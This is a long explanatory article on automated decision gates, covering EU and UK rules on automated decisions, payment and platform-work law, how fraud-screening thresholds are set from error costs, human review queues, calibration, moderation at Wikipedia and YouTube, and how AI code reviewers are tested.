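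For years, companies could read the word "solely" in Article 22 as exempting decisions where a person or another company took the last step. The EU's Court of Justice made that reading much harder to defend in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

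SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the case, after receiving a poor score from the agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was poor. The judges worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because OQ would have had to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory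 acts can be automated individual decisions* concludes that the agency, not just the lender, now has to comply with Article 22. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can't wait for somebody to object before complying.

The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning could easily apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks or shops. It also matters within a single company. If a gate holds suspicious accounts for review and the reviewers confirm 99 per cent of its suggestions, a regulator could conclude that the reviewers draw strongly on the score and that the decision is in substance automated. The operator could answer that the gate is right 99 per cent of the time, but to be convincing it would need evidence that reviewers look at other information and overturn the gate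 when it is wrong.

The Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. It is also unclear which verdicts are "similarly significant". Freezing the account that receives somebody's salary probably qualifies, but declining a €20 card payment probably doesn't. An operator who is unsure would be safer treating account closures and long suspensions as covered.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. The member states agreed their position on the wider GDPR reform in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will start only once Parliament has agreed its own.

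### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions, but it must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the result.

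The old restrictions largely survive for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Another exception, which fraud teams could easily miss, applies to companies that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for using personal data. Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes this basis as covering the detection and prevention of crime and not requiring the usual balancing exercise. Under the new Article 22B, a company that relies on it, even partly, may not take a significant decision solely by automated means. A bank that wants to close accounts without human involvement therefore needs a different legal basis.

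In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful" human involvement in it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance. British companies with customers in the EU generally have to meet the stricter EU rule for those customers.

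### Suspending couriers and drivers

Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use automated checks to detect workers who share accounts or fake deliveries. A worker who is wrongly blocked loses income, often the same day. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than the GDPR by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. These duties protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

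A short automatic freeze can be justified for a bank account under attack, but it would probably break the directive if a platform used it on a courier's account, because a freeze is already a suspension. The gate can still collect the evidence and put the case at the top of a human reviewer's queue.

A directive binds companies in a member state only once that state has written it into national law, and most states missed the Platform Work Directive's deadline of 2 December 2026. In late November, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted three states that had passed the necessary laws (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Lithuania also met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a report by the Hungarian site 444 based on EUobserver's count. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans,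 and a few, such as Sweden and Bulgaria, had parts of the directive in place. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court, and the fines can be large. Human Rights Watch cites the €34 million that Germany had to pay in 2025 for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers. Such fines don't much help a suspended courier in Berlin, because the courier usually can't enforce the platform work directive against a private company until Germany acts. In the meantime the courier can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, although the meaning of "solely" in it is uncertain. A platform that works in several countries will probably find it simpler to have a person decide every suspension now than to keep a different process for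 each country.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act mostly does not apply to these gates. Its heaviest duties, including record-keeping, human oversight and tests of accuracy, fall on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July moved the start of these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

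The list includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness but expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The exception depends on what the system is used for, so a bank that used its fraud score to decide how much to lend would be assessing creditworthiness and could not expect the exception to apply.

Neither content moderation nor code review appears in the high-risk list, but both could still come under its entry on employment, which covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers or help decide whether to dismiss them. A company would not take on high-risk duties just by letting an AI reviewer block a pull request, but it might if it used the reviewer's findings in developers' performance ratings. A gate that helps decide whether a courier keeps an account is more likely to fall under the entry.

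Otherwise, few legal rules govern who or what must approve a code change. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, instead regulates the product, making manufacturers responsible for the security of the software they sell, whoever approved the code. US financial-reporting law also requires companies to control changes to the systems behind their financial accounts, which probably explains why Meta excludes such code from automatic approval.

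### Stopping suspicious payments

The EU's current payment rules come from a 2015 directive, PSD2. Banks must monitor transactions for fraud and normally have to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, so wrongly approving one already costs them money. A bank may block a card on objectively justified suspicion of fraud. If it refuses a payment, it must tell the customer and, where possible, give the reasons. Since 9 October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account on euro transfers.

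PSD2 gives much less help to a customer whom a fraudster tricks into sending the money. In October 2024, the UK began requiring banks to refund most victims of such scams when the payment is made within the country. It also gave banks more time to investigate. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can now hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order, rather than the first. It has to tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

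The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would turn banks' power to stop a payment into a duty. Under the agreed text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, banks would have to monitor every payment before carrying it out and suspend it if they had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If a bank let such a payment through, the customer would bear none of the loss unless the customer was the fraudster, and the bank would have to prove that it had followed the rules.

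The regulation is not yet law. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that Parliament's vote is provisionally scheduled for 14 December 2026 and that most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably between November 2028 and January 2029. Banks that are choosing a fraud system now should still read it, because three of its provisions affect how a gate has to work.

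Many fraud models flag payments that differ from the customer's habits, as the language model tested at Coinbase did. A bank could use such a model, but being unusual does not by itself make a payment suspicious, so the bank would need further evidence to justify a block, such as an existing link between the payee's account and fraud.

A refusal must also come with specific reasons, and for instant transfers the bank must send those reasons within 10 seconds of receiving the order. No employee can write an explanation that fast, so the gate itself will have to produce reasons a customer can understand, not just a risk score.

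Banks would also have to share data about suspected fraud with each other, but could not close an account or turn away a customer solely because of another bank's data, without assessing it. That should slow the spread of one bank's mistake to others.

The agreed text protects blocked customers in other ways. A bank that blocks a card must check within two business days whether the reasons still hold, and provide free human support at least during business hours. It can't charge a fee for refusing a payment on suspicion of fraud. Still, some banks will block more payments, because a bank that ignores a justified suspicion can lose the whole amount, while the provisions on suspicious payments set no fixed compensation for an honest customer whose rent arrives late. The bank's own records could also be used against it, since a high score on a payment it let through is evidence that it had reason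 to suspect fraud.

### The United States

American federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22 or the Digital Services Act. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up, so whether a user gets an explanation or an appeal depends largely on the platform's own policy.

The protections that do exist apply to particular kinds of decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons, even if the lender used a complicated model. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, so banks have the same reason to screen payments as in Europe. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will go further than federal law by requiring businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including some about financial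 services, to give notice and, with exceptions, let people opt out.

### The rules by type of gate

| Gate | Rule and date | What it demands | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and accounts on online platforms, EU | Digital Services Act, since February 2024 | Reasons for each restriction, disclosure of automation, published error indicators, complaints that staff supervise | The threshold, the error formula, whether a person sees the first verdict |
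| Significant decisions about a person, EU | GDPR Article 22, since May 2018 | A contract, a law or consent to justify full automation; safeguards such as human intervention | How to make human review genuine, and the borderline cases of "significant" |
| Significant decisions about a person, UK | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, since 5 February 2026 | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Whether to automate, unless sensitive data or the new crime-prevention basis is involved |
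| Accounts of couriers and drivers, EU | Platform Work Directive, due 2 December 2026; late in most states | A human decision to suspend, written reasons, review within two weeks | What the gate flags and what evidence it collects |
| Payments, EU, now | PSD2 | Fraud monitoring, refunds of unauthorised payments, notice of refusals | When suspicion is strong enough to stop a payment |
| Payments, EU, from about late 2028 | Payment Services Regulation, awaiting Parliament's vote | Suspension on justified suspicion, specific reasons, free human support for blocked cards | The model, the threshold and the evidence needed beyond "unusual" |
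| Code changes | No general rule on who approves; the AI Act may apply from December 2027 if findings are used to rate staff | Secure products and controlled financial systems, however the company reviews code | Nearly everything about the gate itself |

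## Setting the score at which the gate blocks

The law mostly leaves the threshold to the operator. Lowering the threshold stops more fraud or abuse but also blocks more honest people. This trade-off is easiest to calculate for card payments, because both kinds of error have a monetary cost.

### How a card payment is screened

Suppose a customer orders a €100 pair of shoes online. The shop's payment provider, the card network and the customer's bank can each screen the payment, and they have to finish while the customer waits at the checkout.

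The screening uses facts about the payment, such as the amount, the device, the card's usual spending and the shop's history of fraud. It also counts how often the card or device has appeared in a short time, because thieves often try a stolen card repeatedly. A model turns these inputs into a score. Mastercard's *AI is helping banks save millions by transforming payment fraud prevention* (2026) describes one model that sends the bank a risk score during authorisation, and another that scores the merchant and adds a code for the reason.

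The operator's rules then turn the score into a decision. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* explains that shops using its fraud tool can block payments that score above a threshold, ask for more proof of identity when the score falls within a certain range, or apply stricter rules to some products. This proof usually comes through 3D Secure, in which the customer confirms the payment with their bank, for example in its app. Some rules don't need the model, such as one that declines a card after ten attempts in a minute. A shop can also hold an order for a person to check before shipping it.

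### Why most blocked payments can be honest

A hypothetical gate screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 80 per cent of the fraud and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the good payments.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Good | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 800 out of 5,795, or 13.8 per cent, so about six of every seven blocked payments were legitimate. Precision is low because the base rate of fraud is low. If 10,000 of the million payments were fraudulent, the same gate would block 8,000 fraudulent payments and 4,950 legitimate ones, and its precision would be 62 per cent.

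The gate may be worth running even though its precision is only 13.8 per cent. If each fraud costs €100 and each wrongful block costs €5, the gate prevents €80,000 of fraud, and its wrongful blocks cost €24,975. It would do more harm than good only if each wrongful block cost more than about €16.

The threshold could still be wrong, because these totals don't show the results separately for the least suspicious payments that the gate blocks. Suppose the 1,000 blocked payments with the lowest scores include only 10 frauds. Blocking them saves €1,000 and costs €4,950, so the operator should raise the threshold and let them through. The right threshold depends on the payments with scores close to it, not on the average of everything above it.

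### The cost rule

Comparing the expected costs of approving and blocking a payment gives the best threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the gate approves a fraudulent payment, and *C* the cost of blocking a good one. Assume correct decisions cost nothing.

- Passing the payment costs *p* × *L* on average.
- Blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average.

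Blocking is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*L* + *C*) > *C*, so the gate should block when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

With *L* at €100 and *C* at €5, the threshold is 5/105, or 4.8 per cent. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which computer-security alerts deserve attention. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so an operator who can't price either error exactly can still estimate how many wrongful blocks would be as bad as one missed fraud (here, 20).

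A threshold of 4.8 per cent means blocking many payments that are probably genuine. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) gives the example of a €1,000 transfer that a bank should stop even though it has only a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent.

The loss usually depends on the amount, so using one threshold for every payment is wasteful. If *C* stays at €5, the rule gives a threshold of 20 per cent for a €20 payment and 0.5 per cent for a €1,000 one. Applied literally, the rule would stop almost every expensive purchase. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that avoids this by making the cost of a wrongful stop grow with the price. The system either passes an order or sends it to an investigator, and its formula counts the shop's profit on an investigated order as lost.

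Suppose the profit margin is 10 per cent, an investigation costs $1 and annoying an honest customer costs $5. Butler and colleagues' formula then gives a threshold for investigation of a 20 per cent chance of fraud for a $50 order and 11 per cent for a $500 order. However expensive the order, the threshold never falls below the 10 per cent profit margin.

The threshold also depends on what action the gate takes. Asking for proof of identity annoys an honest customer much less than a refusal does. If an identity check costs €0.50 on average in abandoned purchases and reliably stops fraudsters, it is worth doing at any fraud probability above 0.5 per cent.

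### Sending doubtful payments to a reviewer

If a reviewer who is always right can check any payment for €1, the gate has a third option. Passing a payment costs €100 × *p*, which is less than €1 when *p* is below 1 per cent. Blocking it costs €5 × (1 − *p*), which is less than €1 when *p* is above 80 per cent. So the gate should pass payments with *p* below 1 per cent, block those with *p* above 80 per cent and send the rest to the reviewer. These two thresholds replace the old one of 4.8 per cent.

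Real reviewers make mistakes. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud screening on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. It assumes that analysts stop 85 per cent of the payments made by someone who has taken over an account, but only 55 per cent of those that a fraudster has tricked the customer into making. It also assumes that they wrongly refuse 3 per cent of the good payments they review. These rates were not measured, but putting them into the €100 example shows how much reviewer error matters.

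| Reviewer | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| €1 a case, always right | 1% | 80% |
| €1 a case, stops 85% of fraud, refuses 3% of good payments | 1.4% | 19% |
| €1 a case, stops 55% of fraud, refuses 3% of good payments | 2.1% | 7.7% |
| €3 a case, always right | 3% | 40% |
| More than €4.76 a case | No review; pass below 4.8% | 4.8% |

The upper limit falls furthest because reviewers' mistakes cost the most among payments that are mostly fraudulent. If a payment is 50 per cent likely to be fraudulent, a reviewer who misses nearly half the fraud will often lose €100 to save an honest customer €5 of trouble.

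When the queue is full, each review displaces another, so its cost is the reviewer's time plus the lost benefit of reviewing the other case. If that benefit is €2, a review that takes €1 of the reviewer's time costs €3, and the band shrinks to between 3 and 40 per cent. An operator who keeps the old limits will build up a backlog.

On Pix, a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, any payment that nobody has reviewed by then goes through. With six analysts whose shifts followed the busy hours, 2 per cent of held payments went through unreviewed. When the same number of hours was spread evenly over the day, 52 per cent did. With three analysts, the figure was 77 per cent, even though their shifts followed the busy hours.

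Those figures come from a gate with fixed thresholds. Zeimarani and colleagues also tried a flexible gate that held fewer payments as the queue lengthened. With six analysts, the fixed gate lost 12 per cent of the money at stake from fraud, compared with 22 per cent for the flexible one. With three, both lost about 32 per cent. The fixed gate did well only when it had enough staff, so an operator should recalculate its thresholds whenever staffing changes. Amazon's system calculates a range of settings in advance, so its operators can choose one to suit the number of investigators they have.

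Stripe recommends reviewing the payments with the highest risk scores first. That is right if unreviewed payments go through, as on Pix, because the riskiest ones would do the most damage. But if the gate applies the cost rule when no reviewer is free, it will block the riskiest payments anyway. Reviewers then add most value on payments near 4.8 per cent, where passing and blocking have the same expected cost.

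Some operators could also match cases to individual reviewers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that an analyst who is better than everyone else at everything should get only the hardest cases, since one person can't review every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that assigns cases by predicting where each analyst is likely to err, while respecting each one's workload. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average, although the nine analysts on each team were simulated.

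### Scores that are true probabilities

The cost rule works only if the model is "calibrated", meaning that its scores are real probabilities. Of all the payments it scores at 5 per cent, for example, about 5 in 100 should turn out to be fraudulent. Many models rank payments well by risk without being calibrated.

A common cause is the mix of payments in the training data. Because fraud is so rare, engineers often remove most of the good payments before training, much as Meta kept only five harmless code changes for each harmful one. Suppose a fraud model is trained on one fraud for every five good payments, while real traffic has one for every 999. Its scores will be far too high. A payment it scores at 4.8 per cent has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being fraud, so a threshold of 4.8 per cent would block a huge number of good payments. The correct threshold on this model's scale is about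 91 per cent.

*ERP-RiskBench* (2026) recommends two standard tools for this problem. Platt scaling uses cases whose outcome is known to fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. A reliability diagram then groups payments with similar predictions and compares each group's predicted fraud rate with its actual one. The operator needs labels for payments both above and below the threshold, and can get those above it through random release, which lets through a small random share of the payments the gate would have blocked.

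An operator can also choose the threshold by trial instead of by formula. *SecureBank* (2025) tries every possible threshold on a set of past cases and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. It counts a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a wrongful block, which it calls an assumption. The chosen threshold caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and wrongly blocked 34 payments, for a total cost of 34 + (13 × 50) = 684. This method works with uncalibrated scores, but the past cases must contain about the same proportion of fraud as live traffic. If fraud is more common among them, the threshold will be too low.

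A model can also look better overall while getting worse at the scores where the gate acts. Fraud teams often judge models by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random fraud above a random good payment. When Zeimarani and colleagues removed data about the receiving account from their simulated model, its AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.99, but the share of held payments that were fraudulent fell from 6.3 to 2.8 per cent and fraud losses rose. AUC can improve despite such results because it averages over millions of payments that no sensible threshold would stop.

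The worst result in the simulation came when the researchers added so much noise to the model that a large number of payments received the maximum score, and the fixed gate blocked all of them. Wrongful blocks rose from about 400 to about 423,000 over 20 days. Fraud losses and the harm from wrongful blocks together came to 7.8 times the money at stake from fraud, so the customers would have been much better off with no gate. A simple safeguard is to limit how many items the gate may block in an hour before a person has to review them.

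### Wikipedia fixes the wrongful-block rate first

Some operators can't quantify the harm from either kind of error, so they decide how many wrongful blocks they will tolerate and accept the recall that results. For example, the maintainers of ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia, choose the largest share of good edits that it may wrongly undo and set the threshold to stay within that limit.

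During ClueBot NG's trial on Wikipedia in November 2010, its limit for false positives was 0.25 per cent. On the trial page, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the bot's defenders said this limit was generally accepted because some false positives were inevitable. Another editor found it discouraging that a user could feel like prey to a machine and then face a difficult appeal. The maintainers later lowered the limit to 0.1 per cent. The bot caught about 40 per cent of vandalism at the new limit, according to the blog Socio-technologist (2016).

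A fixed limit on false positives still implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that 5,000 of every 100,000 edits are vandalism, and that the bot would catch 50 per cent of it at a limit of 0.25 per cent and 40 per cent at a limit of 0.1 per cent. At the higher limit, the bot undoes 2,500 bad edits and about 238 good ones. At the lower limit, it undoes 2,000 bad edits and 95 good ones. The lower limit spares about 143 good edits but misses 500 more bad ones, so it makes sense only if undoing a good edit is at least three and a half times as bad as missing a bad one. Operators should do this calculation when they set a limit, because they may not agree with the judgement it implies.

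That weighting is plausible for Wikipedia. Volunteers can undo missed vandalism with a click, but a newcomer whose first honest edit is removed may never come back. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) likewise assumed that a wrongful block does more harm than a miss, and tested ratios from 1 to 50. Above a ratio of 30, the best threshold for its model was 100 per cent, so the model was no longer useful as a gate.

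ClueBot NG's high miss rate is acceptable because people also patrol recent changes. Socio-technologist describes setting a separate threshold for which edits a tool shows these patrollers, who make the final decision.

Operators comparing such limits need to check what each one is a percentage of. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, estimated a false positive rate of about 1 per cent for Automoderator, a newer tool that also undoes bad edits. That rate is the share of the tool's own reverts that are wrong, so it is not directly comparable with ClueBot NG's limit, which is a tenth as high. In the invented example, the equivalent figure for ClueBot NG at its lower limit is 95 out of 2,095 reverts, or 4.5 per cent.

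### YouTube in 2020

YouTube made the opposite choice from Wikipedia when the pandemic sent its human reviewers home. Normally, its software flagged videos and people judged most of them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. Without enough reviewers, the company let the software remove videos by itself, accepting that it would take down more harmless ones. Removing only what the remaining staff had time to check would have left more harmful videos up.

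YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). YouTube said this was more than double the previous quarter's total. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. A missed video does more harm in these areas, which justifies a lower threshold under the cost rule.

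YouTube also reduced the harm from wrongful removals. It stopped giving channels a strike (a formal penalty) for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the videos broke the rules. This made creators less likely to lose their channels because of a mistake, though they could still lose individual videos.

The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reported that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstated videos from about 41,000 to 161,000. The share of appeals that succeeded doubled, from 25 to 50 per cent. The reinstated videos were about 1.4 per cent of all removals, but fewer than 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal, so the true error rate could have been much higher. In September, Search Engine Journal reported that YouTube was bringing back its human moderators after the software removed a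 significant number of videos that broke no rules.

The success rate of appeals has since fallen. In a later quarter, YouTube removed 9.46 million videos, received 482,453 appeals and reinstated 72,301 videos, or 15 per cent of those appealed, according to figures published in Google's *Transparency Report* by early 2025. The fall suggests better decisions, but it could also mean that more creators now appeal hopeless cases, as appeals rose from under 3 per cent of removals to about 5 per cent. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users across all online platforms in the EU won about 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions they contested in the Act's first two years.

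YouTube's software sends many videos to human reviewers, but it still removes some videos and gives some channels strikes by itself, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). In December 2025, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, defended the growing use of AI in moderation while creators complained of wrongful channel terminations, as PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* reported. A month earlier, YouTube had re-examined hundreds of complaints and upheld the vast majority of the terminations. This is weak evidence about the overall error rate, because YouTube was checking its own work and the complaints came from social media posts.

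*Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that YouTube is testing a milder penalty for spam. Some channels facing termination get 30 days to fix or delete the offending videos. Creators can also delete all their videos and keep their subscribers. A wrongly accused creator might still have to delete good videos, but that is better than losing the channel.

### Who decides what a wrongful block costs

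In the cost rule, *C* is supposed to be the cost of a wrongful block, but operators tend to count only the part that falls on them. Butler and colleagues define their equivalent as the customer's lost future business or the price of a coupon. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests using the income missed on the blocked transaction, although it also notes that false positives can harm genuine users by cancelling their purchases or disabling their accounts. Under either definition, a wrongly blocked customer who is furious but has nowhere else to shop costs the operator almost nothing.

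Suppose a bank loses €5 on average when it wrongly blocks a payment, and a customer whose rent payment is blocked owes the landlord a €40 late fee. If the bank counts only its own loss, it blocks at 4.8 per cent. If it counts both losses, *C* is €45 and the threshold is 45/145, or 31 per cent. The bank gains by blocking rent payments that fall between the two thresholds, even though blocking them does more harm than good overall.

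The loss from fraud needs the same treatment. If the bank does not have to refund a scam victim, its own *L* is close to zero and it will let too much fraud through. Refund rules correct this by moving the victim's loss to the bank, but they could make banks block too much if banks do not also bear customers' losses from wrongful blocks.

The fraud team should not set *C* alone, because its managers usually judge it by fraud losses. It is better for someone responsible for customers to estimate the cost to the blocked person, and for the company to calculate the threshold with and without that cost. Cases that score between the two thresholds are good candidates for an identity check or review by a person instead of a block. The choice is easier at Wikipedia, because the editors who debate ClueBot NG's limit also clean up vandalism and sometimes have their own edits undone. But the newcomers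 most likely to suffer from a mistake are mostly absent from the debate.

### How one threshold can burden groups unequally

A single threshold can treat two groups very differently even if the scores are calibrated and both groups commit the same amount of fraud. Suppose a bank screens 10,000 payments from long-standing customers and 10,000 from new ones, with 100 frauds in each group. The model has a lot of data on the long-standing customers, so it marks only 200 of their payments as suspicious, of which 80 are fraudulent. It has little data on the new customers, so it has to mark 1,000 of their payments as suspicious to find 80 frauds.

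The suspicious payments have a fraud probability of 40 per cent among long-standing customers and 8 per cent among new ones. Both figures are correct and exceed the 4.8 per cent threshold, so the gate blocks all 1,200 payments. It wrongly blocks 120 of the 9,900 good payments from long-standing customers (1.2 per cent) and 920 of the 9,900 from new customers (9.3 per cent). A good payment from a new customer is nearly eight times as likely to be blocked, only because the bank knows less about that customer.

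Language can have a similar effect in moderation. Google had people check a random sample of Google Maps contributions, such as reviews and photos, and found that its automated decisions were right 88 per cent of the time overall, with 94 per cent in Greek and Norwegian but 72 per cent in Maltese. These percentages combine both kinds of error, so they don't show whether Maltese speakers lose more honest reviews or see more fake ones. An operator needs the wrongful-block rate for each group to find out.

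One remedy is a separate threshold for each group. If the bank raised the threshold for new customers above 8 per cent, it would wrongly block none of them, but it would also let through the 80 frauds, which cost €8,000 at €100 each. Blocking the 920 good payments costs only €4,600 at €5 each, so the bank would keep the lower threshold. If being blocked really costs a new customer €10, perhaps because they have no other card, the blocks cost €9,200 and the higher threshold would be cheaper. The experiment by Pombal and colleagues showed that separate thresholds are not a lasting fix if the training data are biased.

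Better information helps more, because it lets the gate distinguish honest newcomers from fraudsters. An identity check at the first few payments can provide that information, and takes an honest newcomer a minute or two at checkout.

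## Testing the gate before its verdicts count

A threshold calculated from past data is right only if the gate keeps making mistakes at about the same rate on new items. An operator can check this in steps that expose few people to a bad gate. The operator first tests the gate on past cases that were not used to develop it. The operator then runs it alongside the existing process, without acting on its verdicts, to compare the two on the same items. Its verdicts take effect only after that, and at first only for a small share of traffic.

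### Collecting past cases with reliable labels

The test cases should come from the operator's own traffic, and someone has to establish the correct verdict for each one. For card payments, that means waiting until customers can no longer dispute the charge, so the most recent months of payments can't be used yet. The old process's verdicts make poor labels, because a new gate tested against them would score well by repeating the old mistakes.

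People can judge posts and code changes afresh. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for MCR-Bench, a collection of 2,269 code reviews. Two experienced developers checked each case separately, and a third settled any disagreement.

Automated tests are an easier source of labels for code, but they pass too much. METR, an independent evaluator, studied AI-written fixes from SWE-bench, a standard test in which AI systems fix real bugs. It asked the projects' own maintainers to review fixes that had passed the automated tests, without telling them where the fixes came from. The maintainers would have refused many of them (*Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026).

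Stricter tests can make the opposite mistake and fail patches (proposed fixes) that did what was asked. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed the ordinary tests, and the researchers labelled as wrong those that failed a tougher set. They later rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. Had they rechecked only the cases where the AI disagreed with the label, any changes could only have favoured the AI. After the recheck, 55 patches were still labelled wrong, and a language model judged that for 32 of them, the bug report had not asked for what the tougher test checked.

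Cases that drop out of a test set also matter. Because of a faulty script, the same researchers had discarded three patches labelled as incorrect. When they tested these patches later, all 27 reviews approved them. One patch turned out to be correct, but the other two were incorrect patches that every review missed, and a gate needs to be tested on such cases.

The test cases should be more recent than the training cases, as they were when Meta tested its risk score for code changes. If cases are split at random, a fraud model can be trained and tested on payments from the same wave of attacks, which is much easier than detecting next month's fraud. Public test cases may also be in a language model's training data. When Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's larger models, only the bug reports, it reproduced 67 per cent of the lines in the official fixes that could not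 have been copied from the reports. Testing on recent or private code avoids most of this problem.

Engineers also need to set some cases aside for a final test. If they keep adjusting the gate's instructions until it does well on a test set, its score on that set no longer predicts how well it will do on other cases.

### What tests of AI code reviewers have found

Planting artificial bugs is an easy way to get perfect labels, but it can make a reviewer look far better than it is. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models in June 2026 on 100 planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

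Some of that fall is genuine. The planted bugs were in changes with a median of 5 lines, against 117 for the real bugs. But the labels for the real bugs were weak. The researchers took pull requests that had fixed bugs and automatically labelled any lines the fix removed or altered as the location of a bug. A reviewer could reasonably find nothing wrong with a change that fixes a bug. On another set of 50 real pull requests, where people had written the expected comments, the same model's F1 was 0.364. That is less than half its score on planted bugs, but more than five times the 0.066 it scored with the automatic labels.

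In *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026), Pereira, Sinha and colleagues tested eight review agents (four models, each run in two ways) and a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, on 174 known defects. Each defect had been traced to the pull request that introduced it. The best agents found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 per cent, although 78 per cent of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by whether developers liked its comments would have badly overestimated it as a safeguard. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers rather than gate merges.

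That conclusion rests on old models with few tools. The strongest was GPT-5.2, and the eight agents could not run code or look up other files. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, let newer agents explore the whole codebase. Their test, CRBugBench, has 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9 per cent of cases, compared with 47.7 per cent for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

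A more recent vendor test, CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (September 2026), found that GPT-6 Astra caught 22 per cent more labelled bugs than Opus 5.

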